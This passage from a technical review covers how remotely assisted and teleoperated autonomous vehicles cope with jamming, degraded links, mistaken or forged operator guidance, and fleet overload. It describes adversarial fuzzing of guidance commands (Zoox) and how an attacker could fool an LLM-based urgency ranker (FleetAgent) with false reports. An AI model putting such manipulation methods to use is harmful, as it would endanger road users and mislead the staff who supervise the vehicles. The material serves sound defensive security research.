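Liu and colleagues therefore suggest holding each video frame in a buffer until it is as old as the slowest one, which makes the video smooth but delays it. Increasing the delay from 95 to 358 milliseconds means that a car at 50 km/h travels another 3.7 metres before the operator sees the scene. An adversary can also exploit the buffer by making a few frames extremely late, because waiting for them would delay all the others. A sensible buffer waits long enough for most frames to arrive and drops the rest.

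Other experiments found less harm from varying delay. Zheng and colleagues saw no significant difference between constant and varying delay among 19 drivers of a simulated military truck, and *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* reported no consistent effect of variation on completion times. Differences in how the video was produced may explain part of the disagreement. The truck simulator drew a fresh view from each delayed position, whereas Liu and colleagues sent real video through a simulated network, where uneven delays could make the picture jerky or put frames out of order. Jerky video may therefore impair driving more than unpredictable delay does, but a buffer helps with both.

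### Changing bands under jamming

A jammer that covers one radio band may leave another clear. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly a small wheeled robot could change bands by itself. The robot had no human operator and relied on commands arriving over Wi-Fi. It drove two laps round a one-metre square, at a minute per lap. Eight seconds into the first lap, the researchers jammed its current band for five seconds.

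Software on the robot monitored the radio spectrum and used a trained classifier to tell jamming from ordinary noise. One version had a single Wi-Fi adapter, so the robot had to leave the jammed network, find the other and log in, which took 2.5 seconds on average. A second version had two adapters, each already logged in on its own band, so the robot only had to redirect its traffic. This took 141 milliseconds, and the robot's path error was 0.60 centimetres instead of 2.84. A third version, with one adapter and a fixed threshold for detecting jamming, took 6.0 seconds to recover. The jamming lasted only five seconds, so that robot might have done better to stay on the jammed band and wait.

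The 141 milliseconds start when the software reports jamming, so they exclude detection time. The fixed-threshold detector took about 0.6 seconds. If the classifier took as long, the interruption would last about three quarters of a second. In that time, the test robot would travel five centimetres and a car at 50 km/h would travel ten metres.

The experiment is good evidence for keeping a second connection ready instead of setting one up after the first has failed. The jammer sent one steady tone on one band for a fixed time, so the experiment did not test the method against a determined adversary. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer able to follow the link across bands could defeat it. Both bands also ran through the same router, so a router fault would have cut both connections.

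### Stepping down as the link worsens

If changing bands does not help, the operator can have the vehicle send less information, give it less detailed commands, or do both. The signs below are untested rules of thumb.

| What the operator is using | Sign that it is failing | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with full-quality video | The picture falls further and further behind, or breaks into blocks | Slow down and lower the video quality |
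| Steering with lower-quality video | The operator keeps overcorrecting, or stops to wait for the picture | Send waypoints |
| Waypoints chosen from video | The picture freezes for longer than it takes to choose a path | Use object lists and occasional still pictures |
| Waypoints chosen from lists and stills | The vehicle reaches its last waypoint before the next ones arrive | Send goals |
| Goals | The vehicle stops confirming what it has received | Leave the vehicle to its fallback behaviour |

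Lowering the video quality early prevents unsent frames from queuing. If the camera produces two megabits a second, the link carries only one, and the software discards no frames, then after ten seconds the operator is watching a scene that is five seconds old. Halving the data rate stops the delay from growing, but it removes detail that the operator may need, including detail needed to check the vehicle's position.

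How far quality can fall depends on the system. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) tested 25 people in a simulator with a built-in delay of about 413 milliseconds. With another 300 milliseconds of delay and video at 2,000 kilobits a second, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of its level under the best conditions. At 500 kilobits a second, the researchers could no longer show that it did. Similar speed does not prove similar safety, however. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 added milliseconds as with 100, but crashes were so rare that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 30% to a more than sevenfold rise.

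Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also propose monitoring operators' heart rates to detect overload before their driving suffers. Their results table does not support this, because it shows heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising together, although one must fall when the other rises. Operators' complaints about the picture are a more usable early warning, since drivers in an earlier experiment the paper describes noticed the loss of picture quality before their reactions slowed.

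When even poor video is too much for the link, the vehicle can send a compact description of the scene. A list of 20 objects, with 40 bytes for each one's type, position and speed, takes 64 kilobits a second if sent ten times a second, about a thirtieth of the 2,000-kilobit video. The operator then sees only what the software has recognised, so a still picture every few seconds is worth adding. Krecht, Budai and colleagues (2023), in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare two other forms of description, a grid that marks each block of space as occupied or free and a cloud of points on the surfaces the sensors have detected. The cloud needs less data but does not mark free space, so an operator may mistake an area the sensors missed for an empty one.

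### From steering to waypoints and goals

As an intermediate step, an operator who wants to keep steering can use a predictive display, which estimates where the vehicle is now and adjusts the delayed picture to match. Zheng and colleagues found that, under large delays, their drivers went faster, followed the track more closely and did less steering work with prediction. But a prediction based on the operator's commands cannot account for a gust of wind or a slippery patch until data showing its effect arrives over the link.

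The alternative is to send positions and let the vehicle steer itself towards them. In *Vehicle Teleoperation*, Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022) analysed 17 people driving a simulated car at about 22 km/h over a link with variable delay. The drivers used an ordinary steering wheel to move an on-screen marker ahead of the car. The control station sent the marker's position about 30 times a second, and the car calculated the steering and braking needed to reach it. Depending on the stretch of track, the car's average distance from the centre line was 59% to 84% smaller than with ordinary delayed steering. In a strong crosswind the improvement was 66%, compared with 22% for a predictive display, because the car could correct for the wind at once.

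The drawback was that the car slowed down for difficult manoeuvres. It kept closer to the line than when people steered it with no delay, so some of the improvement must come from the automatic steering and the lower speed rather than from removing the delay.

Sending positions has another drawback in a contested setting because the vehicle must know where it is. An operator steering by video can keep a car on the road even if someone is spoofing its satellite receiver, but if the operator sends map coordinates instead, a waypoint meant for the road may put the car in a ditch. When the position is in doubt, the operator should choose points in the camera picture, and the vehicle should place them relative to what its sensors detect. The vehicle must also check that the guidance is safe and genuine.

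A list of waypoints has to last until the next list arrives. If it covers 50 metres and the vehicle moves at five metres a second, the operator has ten seconds to receive a picture, choose more points and send them. If this regularly takes longer, the vehicle keeps stopping, and a goal such as "go to the north gate" works better. A goal takes only a few bytes and does little harm if it arrives late. The operator must trust the vehicle to choose the route, but can keep some control by marking a few areas as forbidden, which adds little data.

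### A second network or a cable

With a second network, the operator can skip some of these steps, but only if that network is already running when the first one fails. Cauchi and colleagues sent the same video from a car over 5G and over short-range radio to roadside units. The roadside copy arrived first for 96.7% of the packets they compared, but the roadside network had gaps where buildings blocked the signal or no units were nearby. The 5G network covered the whole route, though packet delivery fell to around 90% in places. Sending everything over both networks doubles the data used and requires a second set of equipment.

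The two networks also need to be independent. The 4G and 5G services in Luxembourg shared the same core network, so a failure there could have disabled both. Satellite links don't depend on local masts, but Kamtam and colleagues list their delay as about two seconds. That is acceptable for sending waypoints or goals but far too long for steering, although newer low-orbit satellites are much faster.

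A drone or ground robot can instead unwind an optical fibre behind it, which carries video and commands out of reach of radio jamming. The fibre adds weight, limits the range to the length on the spool, and can snag or break. It is useless for a car in traffic and does not protect satellite navigation. The operator has to decide whether to use fibre before departure, based on whether heavy jamming is forecast along the route, because it is too late to add it once the video starts to fail.

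When the link improves, the operator should step back up towards direct steering more slowly than they stepped down. Otherwise an adversary can keep the operator switching between steering and waypoints by turning a jammer on and off, as the Ukrainian unit did with the circling drones. The control station could require 30 seconds of steady connection before each step up and allow a return to direct steering only when the vehicle has stopped.

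## Protecting the vehicle from false or mistaken guidance

Guidance can be wrong even when the communications link is working properly. An operator can misread the scene, and an adversary who cannot break into the vehicle may instead try to mislead, bribe or impersonate the operator. In each case, the vehicle receives the same kind of short message, such as a path, an answer to a question or an order to stop.

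### Four ways for guidance to be wrong

Suppose a driverless car waiting behind a parked lorry receives a path that leads in front of an oncoming van. The operator may have overlooked the van. Someone may have removed the van from the video, so the operator drew a path that looked safe. The operator may be an insider who wants a crash. Or an outsider may have forged the command without the operator sending anything.

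| Protection | Honest mistake | Deceived operator | Dishonest insider | Forged command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | No help | Helps only if it also covers the video | Limits what each account can do | Stops it, unless the forger has valid credentials |
| Onboard safety check | Catches paths into obstacles the sensors detect | Same, if the sensors are sound | Same, though an insider may know its limits | Same |
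| Second person | Helps if they look independently | Little help if both watch the same video | Helps unless the two collude | No help if the command bypasses the control station |
| Logging | Shows what to correct in training | Helps if it keeps both the original and the displayed picture | Deters, and identifies the culprit | Reveals a command that no operator entered |

An attacker who steals a valid login looks like an authorized user to the vehicle, so stealing one set of credentials should expose as little as possible. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate cryptographic keys for each robot, with Unitree's robots, which have had credential weaknesses shared across the fleet. He also warns that authentication in one layer of a system does not automatically cover the next. For example, a robot may check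 who has joined its network without checking who sent a particular command.

The most useful measure against insiders may be to stop staff from choosing which vehicle they connect to. Tesla's software assigns remote staff to cars, so they cannot connect to one at will, and Waymo's agents receive requests from a common pool. Waymo also limits each account to the tools its holder has qualified to use, and agents cannot access the systems that enforce these limits. Logs are mostly useful after an incident, but a monitor such as Sentinel can compare them with the vehicle's behaviour as it happens.

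### Protecting the operator's picture

A deceived operator is hard to guard against with the usual security measures, because the operator is honest, the login is valid and the command is genuine. The defence has to start with the data the operator receives.

Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, developed a lightweight way to protect the video from a remotely operated car. Commands are small, so encrypting them adds little delay, but the researchers argue that encrypting all the video could take significant computing power and delay the video. They instead mark the picture with a small encrypted label containing a secret value, a sequence number, the time and the car's location. The control station can then detect a frame that is out of order or does not match the car's reported state. On a test drive, the labels also showed how late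 each frame arrived.

A mark of this kind shows which frame arrived and when it left the car. It is weaker evidence that the scene is genuine unless it also depends on the picture's content. Full encryption may also be more practical than the researchers suggest, since Tesla and Waymo both say they encrypt all communications with their cars. But encryption protects the video only between the car and the control station. An intruder who has already compromised either one can change the picture before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

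### A suggestion the vehicle may refuse

When guidance is only a suggestion, the vehicle checks it against its own current sensor data before and while moving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's cars can reject, adjust or delay a suggested route. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that was sent a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and waited until it was clear.

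Letting the vehicle refuse guidance protects it against all four kinds of bad guidance, because it can reject a dangerous path without identifying why the path is dangerous. Refusal also protects against advice that was good when the operator gave it but has since gone out of date. However, the vehicle can refuse only guidance that its software detects as wrong, and it usually requests help because that software is uncertain.

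On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, says the car sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

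Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It does weaken the broadest of these assurances. The lane was clear, so a check for obstacles would not have flagged the advice, and the software had little basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not resolve itself. Authentication would not have helped either, because the answer came from a genuine agent.

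A second person might have caught the mistake. A mistaken "yes" makes the car wait for perhaps a minute, while a mistaken "no" could put a child in its path. The software could therefore accept a "yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm a "no", ideally without seeing the first agent's answer. The same rule suits any answer that lets the vehicle do something it would otherwise treat as forbidden.

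### Zoox's search for harmful guidance

A company can test whether its vehicles refuse bad paths by sending them such paths in simulation. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did this and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. Hu, Gupta and de Nicola, in *Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands*, started from more than 300 traffic situations and created over 50,000 altered versions of the operator's guidance. They found three valid collisions, all in simulation and on software that was already out of date.

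The tool is a fuzzer, a program that feeds a system many altered inputs and uses its reactions to choose the next ones. A patent document, *Simulated vehicle controller testing using adversarial assistance*, describes a very similar method. Engineers simulate a recorded event in which a vehicle requested help. They describe the guidance with a few numbers, such as how far ahead and to the side a waypoint lies, or when the vehicle should start to reverse. The program then searches for the values with the highest expected damage, which is the probability that the vehicle will accept the guidance multiplied by the harm if it does.

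In an invented example, advice to drive through a red light scores 0.9 for harm, but the vehicle would accept it only 1% of the time, so its expected damage is 0.009. Moving a waypoint slightly towards another lane scores only 0.3 for harm but has a 40% chance of acceptance, so its expected damage is 0.12. The program therefore simulates the waypoint change. After each simulation, it compares what the vehicle did with what the guidance proposed, updates its estimates and tries again. The search gradually moves from absurd commands, which the vehicle rejects, towards plausible ones that the safety check might miss.

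One collision occurred as the vehicle pulled out of a parking space while another car was driving along the road. Another occurred as it reversed into a junction that a car was crossing. The third occurred during a right turn between a car ahead and a car behind, where the altered guidance included an emergency stop as well as shifted waypoints. Because other traffic was moving in each case, a path that was clear when the vehicle accepted it could become dangerous seconds later. Even an order to stop needs checking when another car is close behind.

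Three collisions in 50,000 versions, or 0.006%, does not measure how often Zoox's vehicles fail when they receive bad guidance. The program searched for harmful versions, so a random mistake by an operator might cause a collision less often. But many versions were small changes to the same situation and do not count as separate trials. If the three collisions came from three of the 300 situations, one could equally describe the result as 1% of situations. Neither figure includes weaknesses that the search did not reach.

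The test is better evidence of where the check fails than of how often it fails. *Scenario Fuzzer*, by Hu, de Nicola and colleagues, describes its purpose as testing against malicious remote inputs, but an honest operator could misplace a waypoint in the same way, so the search helps with both. The Black Hat presentation compares the system before and after improvements. It also proposes extending the tests to perception errors, which matters because a vehicle that misjudges where other cars are cannot reliably check a path between them.

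Zoox later told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". In the company's own test, an earlier version of the software sometimes did. Regularly testing the current software for such failures would provide better evidence than the company's assurance.

### Overriding a remote driver

A remote driver's commands take effect continuously, so the vehicle has no proposed path to inspect before it moves, and the safety check has to intervene during the manoeuvre. Researchers at Purdue and the University of Michigan have developed a check that detects dangerous manoeuvres by a remote operator and overrides them before a crash, according to Tech Briefs' *The New Safety Net for Human-Assisted AVs*. It is meant to deal with delay, operator error and cyber-attacks. The researchers also combine sensor data from nearby vehicles and roadside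 equipment, which widens the view and makes communication faster and more reliable.

The notice calls the result "dramatically safer" but gives no test figures. Judging the check would require knowing how many crashes it prevents and how often it overrides a correct manoeuvre. A remote driver swerving round a child may appear to be steering dangerously towards the kerb. Sensor data from neighbouring vehicles could help the check to tell the difference, but a false report could also trigger an override, so these reports need authentication too.

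*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) describes a controller that adjusts a remote driver's steering and speed commands to avoid collisions and shows the driver its planned actions. Without this display, a driver who turns the wheel and gets an unexpected response may suspect a fault or an attack and steer harder against the correction.

### When the vehicle should obey

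If a vehicle obeys every command, anyone who takes over the command channel can control it. If it can refuse commands to guard against this, it may also refuse correct ones, such as an operator's command to proceed when false lidar echoes have stopped the car but the operator can see that the road is empty.

One argument for making the vehicle obey its operator is that people understand unusual scenes better than the software does, and the software requests help when its own judgement is weakest. It also seems unfair to blame an operator whose decisions the vehicle can ignore. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) describes a design in which the operator gives the vehicle a path, watches it drive and takes full responsibility for its behaviour. Even so, the vehicle stops by itself if it detects a collision risk or loses its network connection.

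Letting the vehicle refuse an operator's guidance makes sense partly because its sensor data is more recent than what the operator sees. A hijacked control centre might also misdirect many vehicles, whereas a deceived sensor usually affects one. If the vehicle refuses correct guidance and waits needlessly, the wait will in most cases do less harm than a collision.

Whether the vehicle should obey an instruction that its onboard check flags depends on how likely the operator is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *q* be the probability that the operator is right in such cases, *O* the harm from wrongly obeying and *R* the harm from wrongly refusing. Obeying is better when *q* is greater than *O* / (*O* + *R*). If wrongly obeying could cause a crash 1,000 times as bad as the short delay from wrongly refusing, *q* would have to be more than 99.9%. If the car is stuck on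 a level crossing with a train coming, the two mistakes may be equally bad, and anything above 50% is enough.

An adversary who controls the channel pushes *q* towards zero, while one who has deceived the vehicle's sensors pushes it towards one if the operator still has a true picture. No fixed default suits both attacks, so the vehicle should look for evidence of which one is happening. It has reason to refuse a command that it did not request or that comes from an account not assigned to it. If only the lidar reports an obstacle, while the camera and radar show a clear road, that favours obeying the operator. Without such evidence, refusing is the better default for a vehicle that can wait safely, and obeying becomes more reasonable as waiting grows more dangerous.

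Strict speed limits make the choice less stark. Tesla caps remote driving at 10 miles an hour and lets its staff take control only when the car is moving at 2 or less. The car also checks the connection and its own condition before accepting commands. At 10 miles an hour, a car has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30, but an operator can still move it off a crossing or past a phantom obstacle. A hijacker with the same access could do less damage than at full speed, though a slow car can still cause harm, as happened when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

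The safest way to refuse a command also depends on the vehicle. A car can usually stay where it is, but Sabouri notes that a walking robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on stairs. A walking robot that rejects a command should therefore reach a stable stance before it stops.

### When the operator is unfit or deceived

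Companies try to keep unfit operators away from the controls. Waymo told Markey that 45% of its agents take a random drug and alcohol test every three months. If each selection is independent, about 9% would go a whole year without one. May Mobility asks its staff before each shift whether they are sober and rested, and gives them a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and can report fatigue without punishment. Tesla says its software detects inattention. These are the companies' own descriptions, and most of the measures screen people before or between sessions. Drug tests would not detect that an agent was tired or had been deceived.

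The control station therefore needs a way to reduce an operator's authority during a session. The following approach is untested. Suppose an operator who normally answers in four seconds begins to take twelve, and the vehicle has rejected two of their paths in a row. An abrupt handover could leave a colleague in charge of a moving vehicle in an unfamiliar scene. It would be better for the vehicle to accept only short paths at walking pace for a while, and for the colleague to start watching. If the problem continues, the vehicle stops and the colleague takes over. In *Trajectory Guidance*, the vehicle waits after an emergency stop for a new path from whoever is then in charge, so that would be a suitable point for the handover.

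The arrangement also has to be stable, so restoring the operator's authority should require more evidence than reducing it, as with the return to direct steering after a poor link. That evidence might be a short talk with a supervisor and several correct answers. Restoring authority must still be possible, because the operator may have been right and the vehicle's sensors wrong.

An adversary may try to trigger a transfer of authority, for example by slowing the video so that a good operator seems slow. The control station should therefore measure the link delay separately from the operator's response time. Time marks in the video, as used by Zhang and colleagues, would make this possible. No single sign should be enough to remove an operator, who should be able to request a stop throughout. Authority should pass only to the vehicle itself or to a colleague whom the system has already authenticated,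 so that an adversary who triggers the transfer can cause a delay but cannot gain control.

If false data has deceived the operator, the colleague who takes over needs a different source of information, such as a roadside camera. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) proposes another source for delivery vehicles, a person near the vehicle. An onboard monitor first brings the vehicle to a safe state, and a remote operator then examines the live sensor data. If that does not resolve the problem, the operator asks someone nearby, such as a delivery worker, to help.

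### The Senate's questions about Waymo's remote staff

On 4 February 2026, the US Senate's commerce committee questioned Waymo about the people who guide its cars. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, had called the hearing to promote a national safety standard in place of differing state laws (Senate Commerce Committee, *Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, disclosed that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines.

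According to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026), Senator Markey objected that overseas staff might act on outdated information, hold foreign driving licences and create "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". In a letter the day before, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), he warned that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

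Peña replied that the staff only provide guidance, and that "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." He could not tell the senators how many of the staff worked abroad. Waymo said in a letter two weeks later that about half did. It said that the overseas agents hold Philippine licences, learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive and take drug tests, and that only a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo also disclosed a tool, which it had never used outside training, that lets the US team prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour.

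The extra tenth of a second of delay each way hardly matters when staff only give advice. Licensing is a stronger concern, because an agent who has never driven in Texas may not know its school-bus law, although training could cover that. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

Someone who captured a centre would gain less than "driver-like control", because the cars can refuse unsafe paths and the agents cannot steer. But Peña's answer dealt with remote driving and, as SecureWorld points out, left open how well Waymo protects the guidance itself. An attacker could answer the cars' questions wrongly, and some wrong answers would get past the onboard check. Waymo says it can automatically move work from one centre to another, which would limit the damage once somebody noticed the attack.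 It also says an independent audit in 2025 covered the programme's cybersecurity.

A captured centre's influence would depend on how often the cars need an answer. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often that happens, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. The public therefore cannot tell whether the agents affect one journey in ten or one in ten thousand.

At the time of Markey's letter, only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. His office has since promised a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for the operators' location, qualifications and link delay. A separate bill on driverless trucks would require manufacturers to have a written policy for detecting and responding to false control commands, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. Of these proposals, the reporting requirements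 would probably do the most to reveal mistakes like the one in Austin, if companies had to report the wrong answers their vehicles accepted as well as the crashes that followed.

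## Supervising many vehicles when several are attacked at once

Confirming that a vehicle's position has been spoofed or guiding a vehicle over a failing link can take all of an operator's attention. An operator can manage this for one vehicle at a time, but if an adversary attacks several at once, most of them may have to wait.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The usual estimate depends on two averages, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define for robots. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it to restore its performance. The limit, which engineers call fan-out, is:

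number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one vehicle runs unattended, the number of others the operator can deal with is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding one for the unattended vehicle gives the total the operator can supervise.

If a survey drone flies acceptably alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention (its interaction time), the operator can attend to six others in the meantime, so the limit is seven drones. If an attack on the whole group cuts neglect time to 40 seconds and raises interaction time to 60, the limit falls to about 1.7, and the operator can no longer keep up with even two drones.

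An attack on a single drone also cuts the number that one operator can supervise from seven to three. An ordinary drone takes 20 seconds of the operator's time out of every 140, or a seventh. The attacked drone takes 60 out of every 100, or 60%, which leaves enough time for two ordinary drones but not three. The other four drones lose their supervisor even though nobody attacked them.

### Why the estimate is too high

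Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. An operator at the limit has no idle time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Keeping the operator's busy time below 70% reduces the limit in the example from seven drones to four.

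Interaction time also grows with the number of vehicles. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. With more robots, choosing takes longer and the operator has more situations to recall. Neglect time tends to be shorter in practice than in tests, because people in Olsen and Wood's simulations often stepped in early when they did not trust a robot to solve a problem. An attack probably shortens neglect time further for the whole group, since an operator who has found one spoofed drone will want to check the others.

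Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. An average wait of 20 seconds would cut the example's limit from seven to four. In their experiment, where people supervised four simulated drones on a strike mission, including the waits reduced the predicted limit by up to 67%. Even with highly automated drones that needed people only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. The experiment did not test these limits directly, since everyone had four drones. Unnoticed problems caused most of the reduction, so stealthy attacks may be especially hard to manage. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people with six drones detected attacks about as well as people with three but let more damage build up.

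The formula also assumes that the calls for attention are spread out over time. If all seven drones need help at once, the last one waits two minutes when each interaction takes 20 seconds, and six minutes when each takes 60 seconds.

### Fifty cars in a dead-end street

People can create simultaneous demand without breaking into anything. In July 2025, about 50 people gathered at dusk near Coit Tower in San Francisco and all ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street, which Hoodline (2025) identifies as Telegraph Hill Boulevard. The cars lined up bumper to bumper. Nobody got in, and each person paid a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDOS attack* (2025).

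Riley Walz, the software engineer who organised the prank, made it public only on 12 October 2025, but Bedigan (2025), in *The Independent*, dates the prank itself to July. Waymo stopped serving the immediate area and did not resume rides there until the next morning, according to Hong (2026) in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*.

Walz called the prank a DDoS (distributed denial of service), an attack in which many sources flood a service with requests. The name fits the effect on the ride service, since for about $250, ordinary customers concentrated part of a fleet in one place and made the company withdraw from it. But nobody has shown that the prank overloaded the remote staff who answer the cars' requests for help. Hong doesn't mention them, and a car queuing behind another may wait without requesting help.

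### The blackout that did overload the staff

A power cut that darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is much better evidence, although it was not an attack. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers.

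Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

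The city's emergency dispatchers also spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, across 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending new rides had not cleared the cars already on the street.

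Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems right, because it is sensible for one car to request confirmation at a dark junction, and the trouble came from hundreds of cars doing so at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars need fewer confirmations. An adversary would look for another way to make many cars uncertain at once, so an alert based on all requests from an area would be more useful. It should also sound when requests stop, because a jammer covering a district prevents cars from requesting help. The requests may then all arrive together when the jamming ends.

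### Which call to answer first

When several cars call for help at once, a better rule than order of arrival or urgency alone is to divide the harm each car does per minute of waiting by the minutes of help it needs, and start with the highest result. Order of arrival is fair, but a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind twenty that are safely parked. Ranking by urgency alone ignores how long each call takes. Suppose one car does ten units of harm for every minute it waits and needs five minutes of help, while another does four units a minute and needs half a minute. Helping the more harmful car first lets the other do 20 units of harm while it waits, compared with only five if the order is reversed.

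A ranking of calls by harm should include each vehicle's effect on others, so it can't treat each call separately. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first.

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ranks vehicles for an operator. Each vehicle sends a message of about 40 kilobytes containing the nearby road layout, detected objects and their predicted paths, and its own planned path. The message is about 625 times smaller than the raw camera images. A language model on a central server then describes the scene, assesses the plan and gives it an urgency score, where zero means safe and efficient, five means safe but inefficient, and ten means immediate danger. The description is meant to help an operator who has just switched from another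 vehicle.

The researchers tested the scores on 1,982 examples made from recorded drives. Some examples paired a real scene with an unsuitable plan. Another AI model drafted the correct answers, and people checked them. A score failed if it was below the correct answer or more than two points above it. FleetAgent failed in 12.12% of cases. The general-purpose model it is built on failed in 15.14% and GPT-4o in 13.63%, when both received the same information as text. The gap between FleetAgent and GPT-4o is about 30 examples, which could easily be chance. The failure rate also counts missed and exaggerated dangers equally, although missing a danger is much worse.

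Peng and colleagues had no access to a working control centre, so they did not test whether the scores help operators. Scoring a vehicle took 4.4 seconds on average on one graphics processor, so scoring 3,000 vehicles one at a time would take almost four hours. Scoring them in batches would be faster, and FleetAgent's low memory use is meant to make this practical.

### If an attacker can influence the ranking

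The study does not consider an attacker, and FleetAgent is vulnerable to one because each score depends on what the vehicle reports. A car whose sensors have missed a pedestrian sends a message with no pedestrian in it, so its plan looks safe. An intruder in the car's software could deliberately send a message that reports no danger. An attacker could also hide a real emergency behind false ones. If false reports give 50 cars a score of ten and five operators spend 30 seconds on each car, a real emergency with a score of seven waits five minutes.

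No published test shows which defence works best, but several look sensible. The ranking can use evidence that the vehicle does not control, such as reports from nearby vehicles or the police. A call's priority can rise as it waits, so that none stays at the bottom indefinitely. One operator can also spend part of each shift checking vehicles at random, including those with low scores.

Grouping similar calls would help operators handle many at once. If fifty cars on one street call about the same problem, they could appear as a single incident, which one operator examines and answers. But a mistaken or dishonest answer would then reach all 50 cars. A second person should therefore confirm any grouped answer, and each car should still check its own path before moving.

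### Convoys and swarms

Vehicles that travel as a group share information, so one compromised member can mislead the rest faster than an operator can respond. The group therefore needs to exclude suspect members automatically.

In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), each robot starts by trusting none of its incoming links. A detector on the robot repeatedly scores each link, using features of the radio signal in one experiment. The robot accepts data from a link only once the scores give strong statistical evidence that the link is genuine. The test corrects for repeated checking, which would otherwise make a false acceptance increasingly likely.

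In that experiment, five honest robots tried to agree on a direction while three malicious ones posed as nine. Across 35 trials, the method never accepted a compromised link, and it sorted every link correctly after about 40 readings per link on average. An earlier method accepted an average of 70 malicious messages per trial before excluding the senders, and the robots using it always settled on an unsafe direction. In simulations with 500 honest robots, sorting all the links took about 90 readings.

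The method needs a detector that does better than chance against the attack being used. Radio features can reveal one transmitter posing as three robots, but they may not reveal a genuine robot whose software an intruder controls. Excluding a robot also removes communication links that the group may need. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2024) proves that the remaining vehicles can keep cooperating after they detach from malicious ones, provided they stay sufficiently connected over time. The paper's tests were all simulations. An adversary who compromises one vehicle and also jams the group's radio links threatens that connectivity.

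A compromised lorry is still on the road after the rest of its convoy stops using its data, so the lorry behind it needs more room. Suppose five lorries travel at 80 km/h with ten-metre gaps, less than half a second of travel, and the third is compromised. The fourth has to stop relying on the third's messages and use its own sensors to drop back to about 44 metres, or two seconds. If messages from the front pass through the third lorry, the last two also need another way to receive them. Northeastern University's *CONVOY* project aims to make convoys of crewed and autonomous vehicles more robust. Its description warns that attacks may confuse the people as well as degrade the team, but gives no results.

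### What the operator sees of a group, and when to split it

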